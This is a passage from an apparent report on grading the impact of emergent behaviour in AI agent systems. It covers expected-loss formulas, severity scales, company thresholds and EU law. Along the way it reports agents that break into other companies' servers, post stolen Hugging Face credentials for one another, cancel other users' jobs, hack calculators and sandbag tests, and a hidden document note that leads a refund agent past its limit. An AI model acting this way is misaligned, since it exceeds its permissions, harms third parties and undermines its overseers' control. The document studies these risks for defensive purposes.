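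Behaviour that is rare in a single agent becomes likely across many agents, as it does across many users, so even a hundredfold reduction may be too little for a large group. If the safeguards cut the share of agents that would attempt a break-in from 5% to 0.05%, and 10,000 agents act independently, the chance that at least one tries is still about 99%. One success could be enough if the agents share a message board. OpenAI found that a single agent had posted 14 Hugging Face credentials on such a board for the others to use.

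## Grading emergent behaviour by its impact

When OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge the agents' message board in June 2026, they needed to estimate what it might lead to. They could not have worked out how urgent the problem was from the label "emergent". Ferreira and colleagues recommend managing undesirable emergence as a risk, which means assessing how much a behaviour matters as well as whether it is emergent.

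Four quantities need separate estimates:

- **Departure from expectations:** how far the behaviour is from what a named person forecast.
- **Frequency:** how often the behaviour occurs, for example per task or per day.
- **Escape rate:** how often the behaviour gets past the safeguards and causes harm.
- **Severity:** how bad the harm is when it happens.

How surprising a behaviour is depends on what the forecaster knew, so it is no guide to severity, which depends on what the system can affect. Calculator hacking was far more common in GPT-5.4 than OpenAI had forecast, but a user who got the right answer suffered little harm. A deadlock in an emergency dispatch system would surprise few engineers but could kill people. Surprises still deserve attention, because the same gap in the forecaster's knowledge may have made other forecasts wrong.

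### The expected loss

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, combines frequency, escape rate and severity in one formula:

expected loss per task = P(behaviour) × P(harm | behaviour) × average severity

P(behaviour) is the chance that the behaviour occurs in one task. P(harm | behaviour) is the chance that it then causes harm despite the safeguards. The average severity covers only the cases in which harm occurs.

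Suppose a company uses a team of AI agents to buy parts. In case A, two agents order the same part. Half the time someone cancels the second order for free, and otherwise the company pays a $20 fee. In case B, the agents approve a fraudulent invoice because each assumes another has checked it. The bank stops nine out of ten of these payments, and the others cost the company $5 million each.

| | Case A | Case B |
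|---|---|---|
| Chance of the behaviour per task | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of harm given the behaviour | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Average severity | $20 | $5 million |
| Expected loss per task | $0.10 | $5 |
| Chance of seeing the behaviour in 300 test runs | 95% | 0.3% |

Over a million tasks, the company should expect behaviour A to cause about 5,000 small losses, worth $100,000 in total, and behaviour B to cause one loss of $5 million. A tester who runs 300 tasks and records only whether each behaviour appears will probably find A and miss B, although B costs 50 times as much. The tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing B.

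The formula also helps the company decide what to change. If the bank stopped 99 out of 100 fraudulent payments instead of nine out of ten, the expected loss from B would fall to $0.50 per task, even though the agents behaved no better. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators consider the impact of each way the system can fail, which risks the safeguards do not cover, and which risks would appear if a safeguard failed.

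Srivastava applies the formula only to harm that follows a failure, and treats two other sources of harm separately. The first is a system that does harm while behaving exactly as its designers intended. Many emergent harms are of this kind, as when Waymo's cars honked at one another in their parking lot. Because no failure is involved, the expected loss is the chance of the harmful behaviour times its average severity. The second source is deliberate misuse, where the expected loss is the chance of an attempt, times the chance that it succeeds, times the average severity of a success. The chance of an attempt is hard to estimate because attackers respond to the safeguards they meet.

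### What makes a harm severe

The formula needs severity in a measured unit, such as dollars or hours. A single number can hide important differences, so it helps to record several components.

Reach is the number of people or organisations affected, and duration is how long the harm lasts. Impact also depends on who is affected. A robotaxi that delays a passenger by 40 minutes causes annoyance, but if it delays an ambulance for that long, a patient could die.

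*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) assesses reversibility in four stages: containing the incident, regaining control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society to its earlier state. Recovery can stop partway. For example, Hugging Face shut out the attacking agents and could repair its servers, but nobody can be certain of recovering every copy of stolen data.

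Many harms have no natural unit, so researchers place them on an ordinal scale, which ranks outcomes without fixing the distance between them. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) points out that the order of the severity labels in a widely used set of AI incidents does not justify treating the steps between levels as equal. Level 4 is worse than level 2, for example, but it may be far more than twice as bad.

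An analyst can rank harms using only an order of severity, without inventing a number for each harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) puts groups of people in order of severity, then ranks kinds of harm by how often they affect the different groups. Somebody still has to decide the order of the groups.

### Comparing the published scales

The best-known current scale is in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. A language model uses the scale to rate reports in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms linked to AI. The scale started with 10 categories of harm and now has 13, including psychological harm.

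*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a related scale to ask 272 experts about possible harms over five years. The scale in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is designed for harms to society as a whole.

Other scales have narrower uses. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used a World Health Organization scale to rate how much harm a patient could suffer from a wrong medical decision that an AI model might repeat. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what an AI agent does after an attacker tries to manipulate it.

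| Scale | What it rates | Levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Reported incidents | Five in each of 13 categories | Catastrophic |
| Saeri and colleagues | Possible harms from late 2025 to late 2030 | Five | For example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Scenarios of harm to society | Six | For example, at least 500 million deaths |
| WHO scale | Possible harm to one patient | Five | Death |
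| *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* | An agent's actions | Seven | A chain of harmful actions that get worse |

The WHO scale places one death at its highest level, while Saeri and colleagues call it "substantial" and Wisakanto and colleagues call it "marginal but non-trivial". Each label makes sense for its purpose, but readers can't interpret a report that a behaviour reached "level 3" unless it names the scale.

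The agent scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* shows how much a rating depends on what the scale measures. Level 2 covers reversible actions that affect only the current user, and level 3 covers irreversible ones. At level 4 the action affects someone else, and at level 5 the agent gains new powers, for example by obtaining an access token. Deleting a user's only copy of a thesis would therefore be level 3, while sending one unwanted message to a stranger would be level 4. The attack on Hugging Face would rank at level 5 or above because the agents obtained credentials, whether it harmed ten people or ten million. This makes the scale a poor way to estimate losses, though it is good for spotting an agent that has escaped its limits.

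Scales also differ on near misses. An older scale in the AI Incident Database gave near misses the same level as actual harm. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster" for actual harm, and "hazard" and "serious hazard" for potential harm. Separating the two is better for testing, because a tester needs to know both what happened and what could have happened.

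### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the space and nuclear industries estimate the risk of rare accidents by tracing the sequences of events that could cause them. For a nuclear plant, they estimate the chance of each sequence that could damage the reactor core. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to AI. They use broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact figures because nobody has reliable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

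An assessment goes through these steps:

1. The assessors choose one aspect of the system. It can be a capability, an area of knowledge, a form of access such as an internet connection, or a part of society that the system could harm.
2. They imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and look for harms that become possible.
3. They write each harm as a chain of events. They work forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and consider both what the system might do too well and what it might do badly.
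4. They choose a severity level from 1 to 6 for the outcome.
5. They estimate the chance of each step and combine them into a likelihood level from 0 to 8 for a fixed period, such as a year.
6. They look up the pair of levels in a table, which gives a risk level from 0 to 9.

They also record their evidence and assumptions throughout.

In the fifth step, an assessor could estimate the likelihood of a misuse scenario by multiplying the chance that the system has a capability, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If these are 90%, 5% and 2%, the result is 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100. This falls in likelihood level 5, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the outcome is at severity level 3, the table gives a risk level of 4.

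The severity levels cover an enormous range:

| Level | Name | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The steps between levels get larger towards the top. The minimum number of deaths rises by a factor of 20 from level 1 to level 2, and by a factor of about 140 from level 5 to level 6. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one.

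Some of the figures need checking. At four of the six levels, one death corresponds to $10 million in damage, but at level 4 it corresponds to $1 million. The "$40 billion" there may be a slip for $400 billion. The threshold for unemployment is 12 million people at level 4 but 15,000 at level 5, which must be an error.

To find emergent risks, the method's more thorough assessments have assessors go through pairs of aspects and look for harms that neither could cause alone. Wisakanto and colleagues also give an example with three aspects, in which skill at logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system could together allow an attack that no two of them would. There are too many groups of three or more to check them all, so assessors have to rely on known threats and their own imagination for those.

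When a team's estimates differ widely, its members compare their reasons and may revise their figures. The final result uses the highest remaining estimate. The overall score is likewise the highest risk level of any scenario, not the average, so harmless scenarios cannot offset a dangerous one. However, one overly pessimistic estimate can set the score. A system with one scenario at level 7 also gets the same score as a system with 30 such scenarios, although a separate table counts the scenarios at each level.

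This method suits large risks to society better than everyday business losses. The $5 million payment in case B would not reach even the lowest severity level. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment takes substantial expertise and time, and that two teams may get different results. Their workbook was still in early user testing when they published it.

### R-BED, a proposal for single deployments

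R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) is meant for an organisation deciding whether to deploy a particular configured system. Srivastava, an independent researcher, published it as a proposal in November 2026, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

The organisation keeps separate records of how the system can fail, which controls limit the damage, and what the consequences could be. Srivastava does not combine them into one score, because good evidence about a model's accuracy should not make up for missing evidence about a safeguard.

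A register lists possible consequences in 12 categories, including physical safety, privacy, dignity and reputation. Each entry describes a scenario and records who it would affect, how severe, widespread and long-lasting it would be, and whether it could be reversed. An entry counts as high-consequence if its severity is high or the harm is irreversible.

Srivastava distinguishes inherent risk, which ignores all safeguards, from residual risk, which accounts for safeguards shown to work. A good safeguard lowers the residual risk, but a high-consequence entry stays high-consequence. Otherwise, a team could use a safeguard to justify less testing, including of the safeguard itself.

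A safeguard earns credit in four stages: it exists, reviewers have approved its design, measurements show that it works, and independent testers have confirmed the measurements. Testers can measure its effect by running the same tests with it switched on and off. In a made-up example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, so the observed rate falls by 96%, from 30% to 1.25%. Because these samples are small, Srivastava compares the lowest plausible rate without the safeguard to the highest plausible rate with it, which supports claiming only a 59% reduction.

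In another invented example, a customer-service agent can issue refunds up to a limit. In 3 of 20 tests, a note hidden in a document led the agent to attempt a refund above the limit. Its reply to the customer could still look normal, so a tester who graded only the replies might have missed the problem.

The company then added a check on its own server, outside the model. The hidden notes still led the agent to attempt large refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts went through. In the formula, the check lowered the chance of harm given the behaviour but didn't change the chance of the behaviour itself. With only 60 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Srivastava's rules would allow only a 30-day trial on 5% of customer requests, partly because the company had no evidence from real use.

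The agent could also show one customer's data to another. Srivastava rates this as moderately severe, but it counts as high-consequence because the disclosure cannot be undone. The company therefore needs evidence from someone outside the team that builds or runs the system.

Srivastava also proposes that organisations focus their monitoring where the consequences are worst, rather than where problems are most frequent. Cases A and B illustrate the reasoning, but Srivastava lists the claim that this would prevent more harm in practice as one of seven hypotheses for future studies. Even a complete set of records can describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.

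### Grading benefits

Assessors can grade beneficial emergent behaviour in the same way, by multiplying the chance of the behaviour, the chance that it helps and the average benefit when it does. Suppose the purchasing agents sometimes warn staff, without being instructed to, that two suppliers have billed for the same delivery. If this happens in 1 task in 200, staff act on the warning 40% of the time, and each correction saves $150, the expected benefit is $0.30 per task.

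Impact should be measured against what would have happened otherwise. If the accounting software would have caught two thirds of these errors anyway, the agents add only $0.10 per task. Srivastava makes the same comparison for losses, where a negative result means the system left people better off.

The components of severity also apply to benefits, which differ in how many people they reach and how long they last. A discovery can bring both benefit and harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Artifactory through a flaw that Artifactory's developer could then repair.

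Subtracting harms from benefits is risky when they fall on different people. When agents cancelled other people's jobs in Paliskara and colleagues' shared-budget experiment, an average over the whole group would usually have hidden those people's losses. Reporting each group's gains and losses separately is better. Srivastava also rules out accepting some harms in exchange for profit, and does not put a monetary value on harms such as loss of dignity.

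### Scarce data and disagreement between raters

Estimates of severity are based on limited evidence. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that covers about 1,600 voluntarily reported incidents. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that companies have little incentive to report harm that could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits.

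Incident databases also differ in which events they include. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the AIAAIC Repository also includes events that could cause harm. A difference in average severity between the two might only reflect their inclusion criteria.

Rough estimates can be good enough to set priorities. In the purchasing example, B costs more than A as long as B's average severity is above $100,000, so the estimate of $5 million could be almost 50 times too high without changing the order. If two behaviours have expected losses within a factor of two of each other, a team can rarely tell from the evidence which is worse and should treat them as equal.

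People who read the same report also disagree about its severity. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks of an early version of the MIT tracker that its ratings differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents, and more often for harms that are hard to count. MIT now reports that the tool agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but its ratings could still be unreliable if experts often disagree.

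Precise definitions help, but they also create problems. Mylius does not treat the same level in two categories as equally bad. In an example from Saeri and colleagues, "authoritarian lock-in" was at the same level as more than 1 million deaths but might belong closer to 100 million. Their experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if developers and governments took no extra precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions could move some risks across that 10% threshold.

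Disagreement among raters is useful if the team records it. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave ratings, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers over three rounds. This corrects misunderstandings and leaves real differences of opinion visible. Abercrombie and colleagues compared volunteers' conflicting classifications to find unclear definitions and rewrite them. A report should give the range of ratings as well as the average, since a behaviour that half the raters call minor and half call severe needs more investigation than one that everyone calls moderate.

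### Averages and rare disasters

The average of observed cases can badly understate the risk when a few cases cause most of the harm. Suppose a behaviour costs $100 in 999 of every 1,000 harmful cases and $10 million in the other. The true average is about $10,100. Someone who has seen 100 cases has a 90% chance of having seen only $100 losses, and would then underestimate the average by a factor of about 100.

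Emergent behaviour makes impact harder to grade because failures can happen together. In a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars, each car might stall independently on one day in 1,000, or a shared fault might stop all of them at once on one day in 1,000. Both cases average one stalled car per day, but a single stalled car holds up a few drivers, while 1,000 can block fire engines across a city. The shared failure is therefore much more than 1,000 times as severe as a single stall, and nobody could estimate its severity by studying one car.

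Srivastava proposes reporting a stressed loss alongside the expected loss. The stressed loss is the damage in a severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that every agent uses, and it requires no probability estimate. The organisation then considers whether it could withstand that damage. More elaborate statistics of extreme losses are useful only with enough data, which is rarely available for new AI systems.

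### Multiplying levels

Organisations often multiply a likelihood level by a severity level to get a risk score. Because the levels are only ranks, the product can put risks in the wrong order. On the scales of Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, a scenario at likelihood level 7 and severity level 2 would score 14, and one at likelihood level 2 and severity level 6 would score 12. But at the bottom of each band, the first scenario has a 1 in 100 chance of 20 deaths, or 0.2 expected deaths. The second has a 1 in 10 million chance of 500 million deaths, or 50 expected deaths, which is 250 times as many.

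Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this with a lookup table, which places the scenario with 500 million deaths one risk level above the other. Srivastava suggests another solution, which is to estimate the chance that a behaviour will cause harm at or above a chosen level. A statement such as "a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of harm at level 4 or worse" depends only on the order of the levels, so it stays valid whatever the distance between them.

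### Harm that builds up

Rating incidents one at a time can miss harm that accumulates. Gomez and colleagues wrote rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. In one case, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexual or otherwise intimate images of people per hour at its peak, without their consent. They judged that each image alone might rate level 2 or 3 out of 5, but the millions of images together would rate level 4 or 5.

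A second case concerned people who had become distressed or dependent while talking to chatbots. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories but never reached level 4, and Gomez and colleagues had no way to add up harm across categories. The current MIT scale partly fills this gap with a category for psychological harm, but it still rates incidents individually.

Gomez and colleagues partly address this problem by grouping incidents that share a cause and rating the group. Testers of emergent behaviour can do the same. If 500 customers each lose $20 because agents keep placing duplicate orders, testers should record a single $10,000 loss in the register rather than 500 trivial ones.

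### Behaviour that nobody has named

The total expected loss includes only behaviours that someone has described, so it may be low just because few have been described.

Working backwards from the harm helps because many behaviours can lead to the same harm. A team that asked how robotaxis could block a fire engine might have prepared for stalled cars even if it had not foreseen the backlog of requests that stalled them.

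Limits on what a system can do also protect against behaviour that no one has imagined. If the bank refuses to pay out more than $50,000 a day from the purchasing agents' account, the company cannot lose more than that per day in payments from the account, whatever the agents do. The spending limit would not stop the agents from leaking a supplier's confidential prices, so the company would need a separate limit on the data they can read and send.

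## Where a yes-or-no line is still needed

Graded impact scores help a team decide what to fix first, but someone still has to decide whether to release the system. A company can limit the release to a few users or switch a feature off, but it still has to decide whether to release that version. At some level of risk the answer changes from yes to no, even if nobody has written that level down.

### The case for fixing a line in advance

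Setting the line in writing early makes it harder to bargain over later. Suppose a company has no fixed limit and approves each new model if it is no more than 10% riskier than the last. After 24 releases, the risk could be almost ten times the original, although no single decision looked reckless. A limit of twice the original risk would have stopped the eighth release.

Anthropic built its first safety policy, in 2023, on this idea. The company committed to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated level of capability, and to pause if it could not do so in time, as the research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) judges that the policy worked inside the company, because it pushed staff to build better filters for content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

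Some harms are also too grave to weigh against benefits. Suppose a system would bring $50 billion a year in benefits but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so subtracting it from the benefits would favour release. But nobody could compensate the victims for damage on that scale. A fixed limit on the chance of such a disaster can rule the system out however large the benefits are.

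OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Among other conditions, testers must be able to measure the capability, and the resulting harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

### Trouble near the line

A line can make a small difference in score look like a difference in kind. Suppose stricter safeguards apply once a model can solve half of a large set of hacking tasks, and testers give the model 100 of them. A model that can solve 48% of the full set has about a 38% chance of scoring 50 or more, and one that can solve 52% has about a 31% chance of scoring below 50. The two are almost equally dangerous, but a company could restrict the weaker one and release the stronger one.

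More testing does not always settle the matter. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

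Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) warn in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* that companies could also deliberately stay below a legal threshold to escape scrutiny. A company could do this by preparing its model badly for the test. A model might also underperform on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. To account for this, OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and uses a cautious upper estimate if it finds sandbagging that it cannot overcome.

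### How companies word their thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for cyberattacks, the latter in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Company and risk | Threshold | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a comparable cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | A reasoned case in a risk report, with no fixed test | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment checks, and outside review of the risk report |
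| OpenAI: cyberattacks, "Critical" level | With tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | Automated tests with trigger scores set in advance, expert assessment and overall judgement | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks, first level | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Early-warning tests with a separate alert level | A response plan, and a review of the safety case before release |

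Anthropic judges whether the pace of progress has doubled by results, not by how productive its researchers feel. If computation and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 the company added that steady or slowing progress does not meet this part of the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

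The pace of progress is a property of the whole company, including its staff and computers, so a test of one model cannot establish it. In its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic stated with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true.

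In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had decided that the model was below the threshold. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but its best task-based tests had saturated, with models scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

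METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed Anthropic's case twice. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low". In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This suggests that a graded judgement can be easier to agree on than a yes-or-no one.

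### When a company reaches its own line

Anthropic also changed what its lines commit it to in its February 2026 rewrite, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors or when those competitors also have strong safety measures. It must also explain in its risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks.

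A reasonable argument for this is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. But the change weakens the claim that a line fixed in advance is hard to renegotiate, because Anthropic changed the consequences of crossing its higher lines before it reached them. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce that it is doing so, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

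On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model, might meet the Critical threshold, the highest in the company's framework for cyberattacks. By then, OpenAI was revising the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold based on several kinds of evidence rather than a fixed test score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data had contained some of the answers. The company then built a test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by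 experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The framework allows the release of such a model if safeguards reduce the risk enough, so the release did not in itself break it. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of those tests, and Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

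The process depended heavily on OpenAI's own judgement. The 2025 framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them when it wrote the framework. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back a large training run until 28 August. It then announced in a single statement that Astra had crossed the line and that the safeguards were sufficient.

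Google DeepMind's alert level is meant to give more time. It should be low enough that a model sets it off before reaching the threshold, even if months pass between rounds of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks but not the threshold, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

### Risk and classification in European law

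The European Union's AI Act combines a graded definition of risk with a yes-or-no classification. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, the two quantities in the expected-loss formula. But a general-purpose model falls under the Act's stricter rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model as subject to the stricter rules.

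A line based on training computation is easy to apply because a provider can estimate before training whether a model will cross it, but it is a poor measure of harm. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) quotes a passage of the Act under which systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depends on its autonomy, its access to tools and how people misuse it. Two companies could give the same model very different tools and permissions without changing the amount of computation used to train it.

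The same passage mentions chain reactions that affect an entire city. The San Francisco blackout resembles that description, but the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of general-purpose models. A similar failure in a European fleet that ran only specialised driving software would fall outside this category, even if it delayed many ambulances. Other rules might apply.

Providers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to grade each systemic risk by estimating its probability and severity. They must also define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that their model has not reached, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a California law on advanced AI.

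### Emergence as a legal criterion

European lawmakers drafting the Act needed a way to distinguish general-purpose systems from those with a fixed purpose. The draft was so vague that in a survey of European start-ups, 45% said their systems were general-purpose and another 13% did not know. In a 2023 analysis, Uuk and colleagues considered four possible criteria: how many distinct tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how easily it adapts to new ones, and whether it develops emergent abilities.

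Emergence was an attractive criterion because a developer cannot confine a system to a fixed purpose if it can acquire abilities that nobody planned. But Uuk and colleagues found that regulators cannot always identify such systems in advance, because researchers did not know well enough which systems would show emergence. Even after a model was finished, its developers might discover an ability only when somebody entered the right kind of prompt.

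Uuk and colleagues argued that a system is probably general-purpose if testers observe emergence, but may be general-purpose even if they do not. This makes emergence a weak basis for a legal duty, because a company needs to know whether the duty applies before it launches a product. Uuk and colleagues proposed that passing an agreed threshold on any of the four criteria should be enough to classify a system as general-purpose, but recommended that regulators consider all four together.

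Either definition of emergence would also have caused problems. A developer could have escaped the 2022 definition by not training smaller models for comparison, and the broad definition would have covered even a network that only sorts photographs. The final Act uses capabilities and computation instead, although its definition of a general-purpose model still refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks".

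### Perplexity as a yardstick

A graded measure can have the same weakness as a yes-or-no line if it measures the wrong thing. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

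Perplexity is e^loss, so it is another measure of how well a model predicts text. A loss of 2.2 gives a perplexity of about 9, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.1 gives about 8.2. Perplexity is finely graded, and developers can already forecast it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would defeat the limit's purpose, since such training can improve a model's performance on difficult tasks without improving its ability to predict text.

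Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure impact. A model has the same perplexity on a given text whether its agents work alone or share a message board, and whether or not they can reach another company's servers. Those differences mattered greatly in the attack on Hugging Face. A cap on capability could still serve as a warning or slow the whole industry, but staying below it does not show that a company's system is safe as configured.

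### Lines on a graded scale

These frameworks are moving unevenly towards a system in which testers measure risk or capability by degree and the organisation fixes in advance the points at which it must act, setting them low enough to allow for error. OpenAI's trigger scores, Google DeepMind's alert levels and the safety margin in the EU's code each have some of these features.

In the hacking example, the company could act when a model solves 40 of the 100 tasks instead of 50. A model that can solve half of all such tasks would then have less than a 2% chance of scoring too low to trigger the safeguards. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms, since a model that can solve only 42% would trigger the safeguards about 70% of the time. A larger test allows a smaller margin. With 1,000 tasks, acting at 467 would give about the same protection as acting at 40 out of 100.

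The margin has to cover sampling error, which is the easiest part to calculate. It also has to cover poor prompting during the test and improvements that users make afterwards, and extra test questions do not help with either. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of models. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It now argues each case separately, which is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check.

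An organisation can set its limit for emergent behaviour by the consequences instead of the model's skill. For example, it might decide not to run a system if the chance of harm at level 4 or worse on a named scale exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year. If its past forecasts of rare behaviour have often been wrong by up to a factor of ten, it should apply that rule once the estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. Someone outside the team that wants to launch the system should make the estimate, because a team close to its release date can easily find reasons to ignore the safety margin.

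## What emergence testing should confirm and what it should mitigate

An organisation that sets a limit on serious harm needs tests of the whole system to find out whether it is within that limit. Emergence testing has four tasks, which the team of purchasing agents from the earlier example can illustrate:

- Confirm that the wanted behaviour of the whole system is present. The company wants the agents to notice when two suppliers bill for the same delivery.
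- Confirm that foreseen harms stay absent or rare. The company knows that the agents may approve a fraudulent invoice because each assumes another has checked it.
- Search for behaviour that nobody has listed.
- Check that each mitigation works on the whole system. A daily limit on payments has to hold when 20 agents spend at once.

Confirming tests cover the expected behaviour in Kopetz and colleagues' four categories, and the search covers the unexpected behaviour. The two also differ in the evidence they require, since seeing a behaviour once proves that it can happen, but showing that it is rare takes many runs.

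*Testing unintended consequences in simulation* (2020), which concerns driverless vehicles and defence systems, argues that existing testing methods suit either separate components or demonstrations of the finished system. It argues that neither kind of method goes deep enough to find and fix unintended emergent behaviour.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

The most direct method is to run the same tasks with the parts separate and then together. Suppose the company is thinking of giving its purchasing agents a shared memory and permission to change orders without approval. It tests all four versions and records how often the agents place a harmful order:

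| | No shared memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to change orders | 1% | 2% |
| Permission to change orders | 3% | 15% |

The memory alone adds one point and the permission alone adds two. If the effects were additive, the version with both would have a rate of 4%. The excess is 15 − 3 − 2 + 1, or 11 percentage points. With 300 runs of each version, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. Kopetz and colleagues might call this effect resultant, because a harmful order is not a new kind of behaviour. But tests of each change alone would have missed most of the risk.

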